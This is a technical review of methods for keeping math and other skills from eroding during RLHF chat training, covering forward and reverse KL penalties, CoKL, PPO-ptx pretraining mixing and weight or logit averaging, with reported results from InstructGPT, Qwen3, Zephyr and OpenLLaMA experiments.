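$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]}_{\text{does not depend on }\theta}\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

Training changes only θ, so the first term is a constant. The second is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on text sampled from the reference. Penalizing forward KL to a frozen reference is therefore the same as sampling the reference's answers to some prompts and fine-tuning the policy on them during RL. The minimum of the fine-tuning loss is the reference's entropy rather than zero, but the gradients are identical.

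The example of a reference that factors half the time and uses the quadratic formula the other half can serve as a check. If the policy factors 99% of the time, its average loss on the reference's answers is 2.31. Subtracting the reference's entropy of 0.69 gives a forward KL of 1.61 (subtracted before rounding).

This makes forward KL simple to run. The developer generates the answers once, before chat training, and can then delete the reference. The Qwen3 experiments used 4,096 stored texts, eight responses to each of 512 problems. With so few texts, the policy may learn to reproduce them over 19 passes instead of learning the skill behind them. The weak protection on OlympiadBench could be due to this or to a lack of olympiad-style problems.

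Reverse KL needs fresh responses from the policy, which is a weakness when the aim is to recover a lost skill. Suppose that after chat training, the policy writes out full working on some problem only 1% of the time. Eight samples will then include a fully worked solution only 8% of the time. Otherwise, reverse KL can make the short answers less probable but has no long solution to reinforce. Forward KL uses the eight stored solutions every time.

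Zhang and colleagues tested forward and reverse KL with their moving reference, using two versions of their algorithm on Qwen3-4B. At the best checkpoints, forward KL scored higher on the 2024 AIME in both versions (61.8% against 52.6%, and 59.6% against 57.8%), but reverse KL scored higher on the 2025 AIME in both (49.4% against 48.7%, and 52.1% against 50.3%).

That is expected when the reference is a recent copy of the policy, because the two KLs differ greatly only when the distributions are far apart. If the reference chooses a method 50% of the time and the policy 55%, forward KL is 0.00503 and reverse KL is 0.00501. The direction of the KL becomes important when the reference is fixed and the run is long, as in chat training.

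### Separating accuracy from the mix of answers

Plain replay has an obvious flaw, because the reference's stored answers include its mistakes. If the reference is right 80% of the time, one in five stored responses trains the policy on a wrong answer. The three-part split that the Meituan and Nanyang team used to prove the correctness gap shows exactly what replay penalizes. With q for the reference's accuracy, p for the policy's, and + and − marking a model restricted to its right or wrong responses, the forward version is

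$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)=\Big[q\log\tfrac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\tfrac{1-q}{1-p}\Big]+q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^+_\theta)+(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^-_\theta)$$

The three terms cover accuracy, the mix of right answers and the mix of wrong answers, in that order.

In a made-up example, the reference model solves an equation by factoring 40% of the time and by the quadratic formula 40% of the time. It makes a sign error in 10% of attempts and an arithmetic slip in the other 10%. After more training, the policy factors 81% of the time, uses the formula 9%, makes a sign error 1% and slips 9%. Its forward KL from the reference is 0.56 nats. About 0.04 of this penalizes raising accuracy from 80% to 90%, 0.10 penalizes almost eliminating sign errors, and 0.41 penalizes nearly abandoning the quadratic formula. A developer would want to discourage only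 the last of these changes.

The simplest fix is to replay only the right answers. This keeps the penalty on abandoned methods and adds a term, −log p, that pushes accuracy up. CoKL, the team's correctness-conditioned penalty, goes one step further and removes that term too, leaving only

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoKL}}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^+_\theta)$$

One part of its gradient raises the probability of the reference's right answers, and the other lowers the probability of the policy's own right answers. The two parts cancel when the policy and the reference give the same mix of right answers.

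To run it, the team had the reference answer each of the 512 problems eight times and dropped any problem it never got right. At every step of chat training, the policy answered eight of the remaining problems eight times each, and a program checked the answers. If all eight responses to a problem were wrong, the second part of the gradient was zero and the update became only replay of the reference's right answers. This happened for 16% of these groups of eight responses with the smallest model and 3% with the largest.

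### CoKL does not reward accuracy, yet it preserves it

CoKL alone has no term for overall accuracy. If chat training cut a policy's accuracy from 80% to 20% without changing the mix of its correct answers, the CoKL penalty would be zero. The theorem supporting CoKL relies on a reward for correct answers to the same problems, which the chat stage did not have.

The team did test the method under the theorem's conditions, in a toy problem with 200 possible actions, 12 of them correct for each type of input. A small network started with about 10% of its probability on correct actions. At a similar final accuracy of about 96%, CoKL kept more of the correct actions in use than the other penalties did, on average over five random seeds. This supports the theory for training with an answer key, but not for chat training.

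The Qwen3 runs do show good retention under CoKL, but an ablation on the 1.7-billion-parameter model indicates that nearly all of it came from replaying right answers. Without replay, CoKL prevented only 4% of the loss in math accuracy. Replay alone prevented 73%, close to the 75% for the full method.

The researchers also tried adding a term that acts only when the policy's accuracy in a batch falls below the reference's. It did not consistently improve math retention, and it lowered the chat reward at all three sizes. They infer that forgetting in these runs came mostly from changes within the mix of right answers, not from a uniform loss of accuracy. These two effects are plausibly hard to separate in a real network, because a policy that still writes its correct solutions the way the reference did will probably solve about as many problems.

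### How the penalties compare

The table gives average accuracy on the three math tests, in percent, and then the chat reward. "Right answers only" means the penalty did not apply to responses that the checker marked wrong.

| Penalty during chat training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 / 73.98 | 35.03 / 37.45 | 56.00 / 49.09 |
| Reverse KL | 34.35 / 61.14 | 41.23 / 38.29 | 23.59 / 37.30 |
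| Reverse KL, right answers only | 24.76 / 62.95 | 36.30 / 38.51 | 56.83 / 43.11 |
| Forward KL | 35.81 / 67.55 | 52.08 / 36.59 | 62.30 / 50.03 |
| Forward KL, right answers only | 36.82 / 69.33 | 52.15 / 36.73 | 62.18 / 51.07 |
| CoKL | 36.42 / 74.44 | 52.52 / 38.12 | 62.22 / 51.27 |
| *Before chat training* | 45.91 / −12.90 | 58.56 / −8.85 | 69.75 / −5.12 |

The clearest difference is between forward and reverse KL. On MATH-500, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 83.60% before chat training. After chat training, it scored 64.00% without a penalty, 69.40% with reverse KL, 79.83% with forward KL and 80.98% with CoKL. All three forward methods, counting CoKL, had higher average math accuracy than both reverse methods at every model size.

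Forward KL also had little effect on chat reward. Compared with training without a penalty, reward was 6.4 points lower on the smallest model, 0.9 points lower on the middle one and 0.9 points higher on the largest. A penalty on math prompts leaves the policy largely free to change its chat behavior, which may be why protection reduced reward so much less here than in InstructGPT's sweep.

CoKL's advantage over plain forward KL is much smaller. Its average math accuracy was 0.6 points higher at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.4 higher at 1.7 billion and 0.1 lower at 4 billion. With only one run of each method at each size, none of these differences can be distinguished from noise. If CoKL has an advantage, it is in chat reward, where it led by 6.9, 1.5 and 1.2 points at the same three sizes. CoKL ranks first at all three sizes in the paper's main ranking, mostly because that ranking averages rescaled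 math and chat scores. The researchers note that CoKL's advantage shrinks when forgetting is mild, and that it then behaves much like replay of right answers.

### The failure of reverse KL at 4 billion parameters

The collapse of the largest model under reverse KL looks more like unstable training than a penalty of the wrong strength. Its β came from the search on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and may not have suited the larger one. But a β that was too small should have given about the same result as no penalty, and one that was too large should have preserved math accuracy and held back chat reward. Instead, both ended well below the unpenalized run.

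The model kept 53% of its original MATH-500 score but only about 20% of its scores on the two harder sets, so the drop probably reflects worse reasoning and not only a failure to box answers.

Restricting reverse KL to right answers avoided the collapse, which suggests that the policy's wrong responses caused it. These probably include the longest responses, such as those that hit the 8,192-token limit without finishing. If the code sums log ratios over tokens, an 8,192-token response with an average drift of 0.05 nats per token has a penalty of 0.41 at β = 0.001, four times that of a 2,000-token response with the same drift. A few such responses could dominate a batch. But this doesn't explain why reverse KL helped the smaller models, which got more problems wrong. The cause remains unknown, and repeating the run with a different random seed would be a sensible first test.

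Forward KL seems the safer default for this purpose. Its coefficient of 1 also came from the search on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but it worked at all three sizes. The forward KL gradient weights every stored response equally, so a single response with an unusually large log ratio can't dominate it.

### Is a checker worth the trouble?

CoKL and the versions restricted to right answers need a program that checks answers. Such a program is easy to write for math with numerical answers, and unit tests could do the same job for code. The paper suggests a threshold on a continuous score for other tasks, but this reintroduces the reward model's errors. Plain forward KL needs no checker and preserved nearly as much math accuracy, so most developers would gain little from the more complex methods except perhaps some chat reward.

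A developer with a checker could instead continue math training alongside chat, an option the team did not compare. CoKL already generates and checks 64 new math responses at every step of chat training, so the developer could use the results as a verifiable reward with about the same compute. This would reward accuracy directly, which CoKL does not. It might also do better on problems the reference could not solve, since CoKL drops these from its buffer.

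The comparison used only models of at most 4 billion parameters, one chat reward model and one order of training, math then chat. In every run the reference had just finished 200 steps of math training, so its answers demonstrated the skill the team later tested. A reference with older or weaker math skills would supply worse answers to replay, and the penalty would have less to preserve in either KL direction.

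## Mixing pretraining data into reinforcement learning

A forward KL penalty replays a frozen reference model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. An older method replays ordinary pretraining text instead. While training the policy on the chat reward, the developer also keeps training it to predict the next token of web pages, books and code. This text contains math and code, which chat prompts often lack, so the extra training can limit changes that a KL penalty on chat prompts doesn't measure. But most published scores for the method are for reading and translation.

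### The PPO-ptx objective

Ouyang and colleagues called their version PPO-ptx. It adds one term to the usual penalized reward:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here z is a passage from the pretraining dataset D_pre, and γ is the pretraining coefficient. The better the model predicts the passage's tokens, the higher log π_θ(z) is, so the new term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed. It requires no reward model and no sampled response. Setting γ = 0 gives the plain PPO objective.

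### One update of InstructGPT

Each iteration of InstructGPT's training began with 512 customer prompts. The policy generated a response to each one, and the reward was the reward model's score minus a KL penalty with β = 0.02. The team split the responses into eight minibatches of 64 and computed a PPO gradient for each. This gradient gives the direction to change the weights to raise the penalized reward.

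For the same minibatch, they computed a second gradient from the next-token loss on passages drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data. They multiplied it by γ = 27.8, added it to the reinforcement learning gradient in the same memory buffers, and updated the weights with the sum. Sharing the buffers matters because Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. If each gradient had its own optimizer, that division would largely cancel γ.

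The team used eight pretraining passages for every response, or 512 per minibatch. The whole run had 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts, so it used about two million passages.

The number of pretraining passages per response matters separately from γ. With γ fixed, using more passages makes the pretraining gradient less noisy without changing its average. With four passages, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout the run. A few early experiments with 32 gave better human ratings but took several times as long. Eight was the compromise, though it still doubled training time compared with plain PPO. Even so, the 175-billion-parameter run used only about 1.6% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

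The effect of a given γ, like that of β, depends on the scale of the rewards and on whether the code sums or averages the loss over tokens, so a γ of 27.8 does not make pretraining 27.8 times as important as the reward.

### Why pretraining text restrains different changes

A simplified model shows how this term differs from a KL penalty on chat prompts. Take one way of changing the policy, let δ be the distance moved, and suppose that the reward rises by a for each unit of distance. A pretrained network is near the minimum of its next-token loss, so a small move raises that loss by about ½hδ². The constant h is large if predicting pretraining text depends heavily on whatever is changing. Along this direction, the objective is

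$$a\delta-\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma h\delta^2,\qquad\text{which is highest at}\qquad\delta=\frac{a}{\gamma h}$$

Making the policy's replies friendlier hardly affects how well it predicts web pages, so h is small and the policy can move far. If the policy starts cutting worked solutions short, it gets worse at predicting textbook pages, so h is larger and the policy moves less. A KL penalty on chat prompts doesn't distinguish between these changes, because it measures only how much the chat replies change.

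At the optimum, the reward gain is a²/(γh) and the pretraining loss has risen by a²/(2γ²h). Doubling γ therefore halves the reward gain but cuts the rise in pretraining loss to a quarter. The model holds only for small changes and for runs long enough to reach the optimum.

It also assumes that reinforcement learning starts near the minimum of the pretraining loss, but supervised fine-tuning moves the network away from it. This may be why Ouyang and colleagues found it helpful to mix in 10% pretraining data when fine-tuning the model that PPO started from, which was also the reference for the KL penalty.

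There is little direct evidence for the 10% mix. The team compared mixes of 0%, 10% and 50%, with one or two passes through the demonstrations. Only the 10% mix stood out, but they concluded that PPO's performance did not seem sensitive to the choice. They judged these runs by human ratings of chat quality, which are weak evidence of whether the mix protects other skills.

### InstructGPT's sweep of γ

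Ouyang and colleagues chose γ by training the 1.3-billion-parameter model with a range of values and testing it on SQuADv2 and DROP. Values of 20 or more recovered the lost accuracy, although the two tests were not equally sensitive to γ. The validation reward fell as γ rose, but only slightly at the values that worked. Raising the KL coefficient to 100 times its default had lowered the reward much more without restoring the scores. A γ of 27.8 seemed to work at all three model sizes, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, and human ratings hardly depended on the exact value.

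Neither test measures code or contest math.

The protection also weakened over time. When the team doubled the run to 512,000 responses on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with three random seeds, scores on both tests started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. Pretraining data therefore seems to slow the loss of skill but not entirely stop it. It also made training on the two smaller models more stable and less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every PPO run on those models with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

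### What PPO-ptx restored

The table gives scores for the original GPT-3, plain PPO and PPO-ptx, in that order. The SQuADv2 and DROP scores are F1, and the French-to-English translation score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Test | Worked examples in prompt | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 58.9 / 48.1 / 58.3 | 62.3 / 52.3 / 63.8 | 69.8 / 52.0 / 69.9 |
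| SQuADv2 | No | 52.0 / 45.4 / 45.5 | 58.7 / 47.4 / 47.2 | 64.3 / 43.7 / 59.9 |
| DROP | Yes | 25.4 / 21.6 / 23.9 | 30.1 / 27.1 / 29.4 | 35.3 / 27.8 / 33.3 |
| DROP | No | 17.7 / 14.7 / 14.7 | 20.0 / 12.3 / 10.6 | 27.5 / 13.1 / 15.2 |
| Translation | Yes | 31.4 / 21.7 / 27.7 | 35.5 / 30.0 / 33.6 | 39.9 / 26.6 / 36.8 |
| Translation | No | 30.7 / 19.9 / 25.8 | 35.0 / 25.2 / 30.4 | 38.9 / 24.2 / 34.3 |

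With worked examples in the prompt, the largest model recovered all the performance it had lost on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of what it had lost on DROP and translation. The translation result is the better evidence because the team had tuned γ on SQuADv2 and DROP.

Without worked examples, the two smaller models recovered none of their lost performance on SQuADv2 or DROP, and the largest recovered only 15% on DROP. On translation, all three models recovered more than half. The results without worked examples are probably the closer guide to math in a chat product, because users rarely include solved examples with their questions.

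Some of the remaining decline in DROP scores may come from answers in the wrong format. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is right, but its F1 is 0.4 because only 3 of its 12 words match. Worked examples show the model the short format. Much of the decline also appeared without reinforcement learning. The largest supervised fine-tuned baseline scored 15.8 on DROP without examples, about the same as PPO-ptx.

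CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias, has 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in the person or group they mention. The score is the entropy, in bits, of the model's choice between the two sentences. On the bare sentences, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.410, plain PPO 0.326 and PPO-ptx, which mixes in pretraining text, 0.413, so the pretraining text brought the score back almost exactly to GPT-3's. When an instruction to be respectful came first, the scores were 0.362, 0.270 and 0.243, so the pretraining text did not bring the score back toward GPT-3's. Web text seems to preserve how a model continues a document better than how it responds to an instruction. If the same is true of math, a model could still predict textbook solutions well while getting worse at answering users' math questions.

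PPO-ptx had drawbacks that the reward didn't measure. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter model gave true answers 55% of the time after plain PPO but only 30% after PPO-ptx, slightly below GPT-3's 31%. The largest model dropped only from 76% to 71%. Web text repeats many misconceptions, so training on it probably restores some of them along with the useful skills. Contractors liked the PPO-ptx models about as much as the plain PPO ones, except that they rated the larger PPO-ptx models slightly lower on prompts written for the original GPT-3.

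### Qwen's findings on code and math

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to addressing code and math. Alibaba trained its first Qwen models using PPO with β = 0.04, two responses per prompt and an added pretraining gradient. With their reward model, the researchers found the KL penalty strong enough to prevent the alignment tax on benchmarks that were "not strictly code or math in nature", such as common sense and reading comprehension.

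Pretraining data seems to have been added because the KL penalty was not enough to protect performance on code and math. But the paper does not state this, nor does it report how much that performance dropped or how much of the drop the pretraining gradient removed.

They say the method works only with much more pretraining data than PPO data, which agrees with InstructGPT's poor results at four passages per response. They also found that too large a coefficient considerably impeded learning from the reward model, while too small a coefficient had only a marginal effect on the tax. They don't report the coefficient or the ratio they used, or scores with and without the pretraining gradient.

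The table gives the closest available scores, the percentages of problems solved by Qwen's pretrained models and by its chat models.

| Model | GSM8K, with worked examples | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 21.2 → 19.5 | 17.1 → 14.6 |
| Qwen-7B | 51.7 → 54.1 | 29.9 → 37.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 61.3 → 59.3 | 32.3 → 43.9 |

These scores don't support the claim about KL and pretraining data. The chat models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which could explain the higher coding scores, and the report doesn't say whether the chat models in this comparison had gone through RLHF. People also ranked the 14-billion-parameter RLHF model above its fine-tuned version on 300 Chinese instructions, some about math and coding. But they ranked overall quality, which doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining gradient.

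A KL penalty might protect common sense but not math because small losses compound over a long solution, as in the earlier 40-step example, while a common-sense question may need only one step. Code has the same problem, since one wrong line can make a program fail every unit test.

Qwen's reward model also had trouble with math. Training on human feedback from everyday chat raised its accuracy at picking the better response from 63% to 75% on the team's own helpfulness data, but its accuracy stayed at about 71% on PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of human judgments on math solutions.

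Qwen's result on reading comprehension seems to conflict with InstructGPT's, where no KL penalty restored the reading scores. The two teams used different reward models and policies, and the Qwen team limits its claim to its own reward model. The Qwen team may also have measured the drop in scores from the fine-tuned model instead of the pretrained one.

### A test on Chinese exam questions

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) tested the same method on a Chinese version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using C-Eval, a benchmark of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions across 52 disciplines. Accuracy fell after PPO, and adding pretraining data to the PPO loss reduced the drop. The paper shows the C-Eval results only as a bar chart, with no separate score for math or programming.

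It is unclear exactly what they compared. The chart has separate bars for PPO-max, their preferred version of PPO, and PPO-ptx, but their list of PPO-max's components already includes the pretraining loss. Either the PPO-max run in the chart left that loss out, or the two runs differed in some other way.

In the team's experiments with a KL penalty, response quality improved significantly while the KL from the fine-tuned model stayed close to zero. If the C-Eval model behaved the same way, it lost accuracy on exam questions after PPO even though its KL on chat prompts stayed close to zero. The researchers acknowledge that they made little use of standard benchmarks and focused more on stable training than on final performance.

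### Supervised data as a substitute

Dai and colleagues had no access to the pretraining text behind Alpaca-7B, so they used supervised fine-tuning data in its place. They took the 52,000 instructions and responses on which Alpaca itself had trained and added the loss

$$-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

This loss trains the policy to reproduce the demonstrated response y to the instruction x. It closely resembles PPO-ptx, but PPO-ptx uses pretraining text, which exercises a broad range of skills from before fine-tuning. The supervised data mostly holds the policy to what fine-tuning taught, including its response style and any mistakes in the demonstrations, and does little to protect skills that the demonstrations rarely use. If fine-tuning damaged the model's math, this loss may even help preserve the damage.

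With only 52,000 examples, the policy may also memorize the responses. InstructGPT's two million passages came from a dataset so large that repeats were unlikely.

Dai and colleagues reset the reference model in each of their three rounds, so the Alpaca data was the only anchor that stayed the same throughout. They lowered its weight, γ, from 8 to 2 to 1. Their evaluations of helpfulness and harm don't show how this affected math or code.

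Supervised data has one advantage over web text, because its examples are already instructions with answers. If the dataset includes many correct math solutions in chat format, training on it is very similar to replaying right answers, which prevented most of the math loss in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The dataset's contents therefore matter more than whether it came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

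### Weighting the mix toward math and code

Ouyang and colleagues drew their passages at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, so math and code appeared only as often as they did in that data. If 2% of the passages contained worked math, a minibatch of 512 would have included about ten such passages. A developer who wants to protect math could raise the share of math passages instead of raising γ.

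The earlier model gives a sense of the difference. Suppose that a harmful change, such as cutting solutions short, affects only math text, which makes up a share s of the mix. Then h = s·h_m, where h_m is the constant for a mix made entirely of math text. At the optimum, the loss on the math text rises by

$$\frac{a^2}{2\gamma^2 s^2 h_m}$$

Raising math's share of the pretraining mix from 2% to 20% cuts this damage by a factor of 100. Raising γ tenfold would cut it just as much, but would also reduce the reward gain from every other change to a tenth. Changing the mix weakens the restraint by less than a fifth for changes that affect only non-math text, so the policy can still learn from the chat reward.

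These numbers are much too neat for a real network, and none of the experiments here compares different mixes. The added text also has to be similar to what the model already knows. If a developer adds math text that the model has never seen, the model will learn new material as well as retain old skills, and the new material may displace something it already knew.

Replaying existing math text also saves the compute that a reverse KL penalty on math prompts uses to generate long solutions. A developer who tries this should test the policy on math problems in both chat format and plain text, because InstructGPT's results suggest that a model can recover accuracy in one format but not the other.

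## Averaging the trained model with the model it started from

PPO-ptx changes how a model trains, while weight averaging happens after RLHF has finished. The developer combines the model from before RLHF with the model from after it, one parameter at a time:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{RL}}$$

θ_0 is the weights before RLHF, θ_RL is the weights after it, and α is the share given to θ_RL. If RLHF raised a weight from 0.30 to 0.50, the averaged model with α = 0.2 uses 0.34. The result is a single model the same size as the originals, so it takes no more compute to run. The main drawback is that averaging usually loses some of the reward gained in training.

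### Why the average of two networks can work

Averaging the weights of two networks that trained separately usually produces a useless network. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of a number with two hidden neurons, one that responds to positive inputs and one that responds to negative inputs. A second network can do the same with the two neurons swapped. Each neuron's input weight is then 1 in one network and −1 in the other, so it averages to zero, and the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

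RLHF starts from the earlier model's weights, so each neuron probably still has much the same function afterward. Two models are *linearly mode connected* if every model on the straight line between their weights also performs well. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) relies on earlier work showing that fine-tuned models remain linearly mode connected to the model they started from.

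In a simple model, reward rises in proportion to the distance the weights move from the starting model. If the starting model is near its best on an old skill, the loss on that skill grows with the square of the distance. An averaged model a fraction α of the way from the starting model to the trained one then keeps α of the reward gain but only α² of the damage. With α = 0.5, it keeps half the reward gain and a quarter of the damage.

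Averaging undoes more of the damage from random weight changes than early stopping does. Each batch pushes the weights in a partly random direction, and the squared distance these random pushes cover grows in proportion to the number of steps. Stopping after a fifth of the run therefore leaves a fifth of the damage they cause. Averaging at α = 0.2 shrinks the distance to a fifth, which cuts the squared distance, and so the damage, to 4%. If training moved the weights in a straight line, early stopping would do as well as averaging.

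### Mixing outputs is equivalent to a larger KL coefficient

A developer can also keep both models, run them side by side and mix their predictions. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proved that this has the same effect as retraining with a larger KL penalty. The best policy under a KL coefficient β gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref e^{r/β}. Raising this to the power α, and the reference's probability to the power 1 − α, then multiplying the two gives

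$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\alpha}\,\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\big)^{\alpha}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\alpha r/\beta}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/(\beta/\alpha)}$$

After normalization, this is the best policy for a KL coefficient of β/α. Mixing at α = 0.5 has the same effect as doubling β, without retraining. In the earlier example, where the reference is right 80% of the time and the reward model scores wrong answers 0.5 higher, training at β = 0.5 lowers accuracy to 60%. Mixing that policy with the reference at α = 0.25 raises accuracy to 76%, the same as training at β = 2.

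The exact mix would require adding up the probabilities of every possible response. Liu and colleagues approximate it one token at a time, by averaging the two models' logits:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[\alpha\,h_{\mathrm{RL}}+(1-\alpha)\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

They tested the approximation on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained one model at β = 0.1, mixed it with the reference at values of α from 0.5 to 10, and compared each mix with a model retrained at the matching β. Values of α above 1 go past the trained model and correspond to a smaller β. With Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, the mixes and the retrained models had similar win rates. A second measure compared the probabilities the models gave to preferred and rejected summaries. On that measure, the mixes and the retrained models differed more as α rose above 1.

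### Why a mix also restrains math answers

The proof describes the best possible policy, but in real training a KL penalty is computed only on the prompts in the batch. Mixing the trained model with the reference pulls the answer to every prompt toward the reference, including math prompts that never appeared in chat training.

In the earlier example of spillover, an update added 3 to the logit of a token that ends the working. This changed one choice on a chat prompt but 40 on a math problem. Mixing the trained model's logits with the starting model's, with weight α on the trained model, reduces the addition to 3α.

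| α | Chat prompts answered directly | Math problems worked through to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 60% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 17% |
| 1 (trained policy) | 97% | 0.06% |

At α = 0.2, the averaged model recovers most of the lost math accuracy and keeps about a third of the change in chat behavior. It still finishes far fewer problems than the reference model, because small changes in the odds at each step add up over 40 steps. A developer who wants to preserve long solutions may therefore need a lower α than one who only wants to preserve short answers.

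Mixing logits doubles the memory and time needed to generate each response. Averaging the weights avoids this and gives nearly the same result when the two models are close, because a small change in the weights changes each logit almost in proportion. The gap between the two methods is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,c$$

where c measures how sharply the logit curves along the line between the two sets of weights. It grows with the square of their distance, so doubling the distance quadruples the error. When Liu and colleagues averaged weights instead of logits for a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the method worked but the model performed worse.

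*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes another way to avoid running both models at every use. It trains one model to imitate the token probabilities of the logit mix by minimizing the reverse KL from the new model to the mix. This requires extra training.

### A GSM8K score for a larger β

Liu and colleagues also report some of the clearest math results on this trade-off. They took Zephyr-7B, an open chat model that its developers trained with DPO at β = 0.1, and mixed its logits with those of the supervised model it started from. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, quality peaked near α = 1 but was still close to the peak at α = 0.5. They reasoned that a lower α might preserve math, so they retrained the model at β = 0.2, which matches α = 0.5.

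| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 36.47 | 43.58 | not given |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 12.74 | 57.45 | 7.37 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 30.02 | 54.72 | 7.23 |

Doubling β prevented 73% of the drop in GSM8K score and lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.14 points. This is much better than in InstructGPT's sweep, where a KL coefficient 100 times the default did not restore the reading scores. The two experiments differ in many ways, however. For example, Zephyr's ranked pairs came from a deliberately varied collection of prompts, some of which may have resembled math problems.

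The GSM8K figures are for retrained models. The researchers used the mix only to find a promising β and did not report the mix's math score. Spillover suggests that a mix would protect math at least as well as retraining, but this is untested.

### Weight averaging against its rivals

Lin and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) compared weight averaging with many other protections. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations with ChatGPT, then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Most of their experiments used rejection sampling. In each round, they sampled 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts from the policy, then fine-tuned it on the response to each prompt that the reward model scored highest.

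The tests covered common sense, reading and translation, but not math or code. Reading and translation scores fell throughout training as the reward rose, while common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell.

The team then tried these protections:

| Method | What it does | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Uses a checkpoint from partway through the run | Rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 of 10 |
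| L1 or L2 penalty | Penalizes changes to the weights | Five strengths of each |
| LoRA | Trains a small add-on to the weights instead of all of them | Several sizes |
| Knowledge distillation | Penalizes the squared difference between the policy's outputs and the starting model's | Three strengths |
| Stochastic moving averaging | Averages weights during training | Not specified |
| Weight averaging | Averages weights after training | α from 0 to 1 |

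The paper plots each method's test score against its reward, with one point per setting. Every method reduced both forgetting and reward. At the same reward, weight averaging kept higher test scores than nearly all the other methods. The paper gives these results only as curves.

The comparison may slightly favor averaging. A developer can test any number of values of α after a single run, while each new penalty strength needs another run, so most of the other methods were tested at only three to five settings. A finer search might have narrowed the gap. But developers would need those extra runs too, so avoiding them is a real advantage of averaging.

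#### Against a KL penalty in PPO

The team also ran PPO with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger coefficients reduced forgetting somewhat, but weight averaging gave a much better trade-off between reward and test scores. If averaging had the same effect as raising β, the two would have given about the same trade-off. The most likely explanation, as in the spillover example, is that averaging also restrains the model on reading and translation prompts, where PPO never computed the penalty.

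Values of β below 0.05 were unusable in this setup. Over more than 20 runs, the model collapsed before reaching its highest reward. Its answers became shorter, it refused questions or left sentences unfinished, and its reward dropped suddenly. The comparison therefore covers only a fourfold range of β, and the penalty might work better with a more stable version of PPO.

#### Against replay of pretraining data

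For the replay test, the team added random pretraining text to the RLHF data, from a quarter as much as the RLHF data to four times as much. Replay needed far more computation than weight averaging and beat it only on reading comprehension. It did worse on common-sense questions and translation.

The researchers blame the small share of pretraining text that replay can cover. Besides the 0.01% mentioned earlier, they give a figure of 0.03%. By their own token counts, the share would be about 0.13%, since four times 400 million tokens is 1.6 billion out of 1.2 trillion. By any of these figures, a random sample contains very little text on any one skill.

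The result says less about a developer who only wants to protect math and can weight the replay data toward it.

### Averaging some layers more than others

Lin and colleagues noticed that the best α differs from one part of the network to another. They split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into an input part, a middle part and an output part, and averaged one part at a time while keeping the RLHF weights in the other two. Averaging only the input part improved both the reward and the test scores. The same happened with DPO and PPO.

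They explain this with a simplified classifier that relies on many weak clues, each of which sometimes fails. If two models do the same task with entirely different clues, their average can use both sets, and its signal-to-noise ratio is √2 times higher. Averaging doesn't help if both models use the same clues or if their tasks have nothing in common. The researchers argue that averaging helps most in the early layers, because those layers do work that all tasks share, such as representing words.

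This account is reasonable, but it describes a one-layer classifier. A model after RLHF probably uses most of the same clues as it did before, so averaging the two would gain little. The theory also gives no particular reason to expect averaging with a chat-trained model to improve math, except through better early layers.

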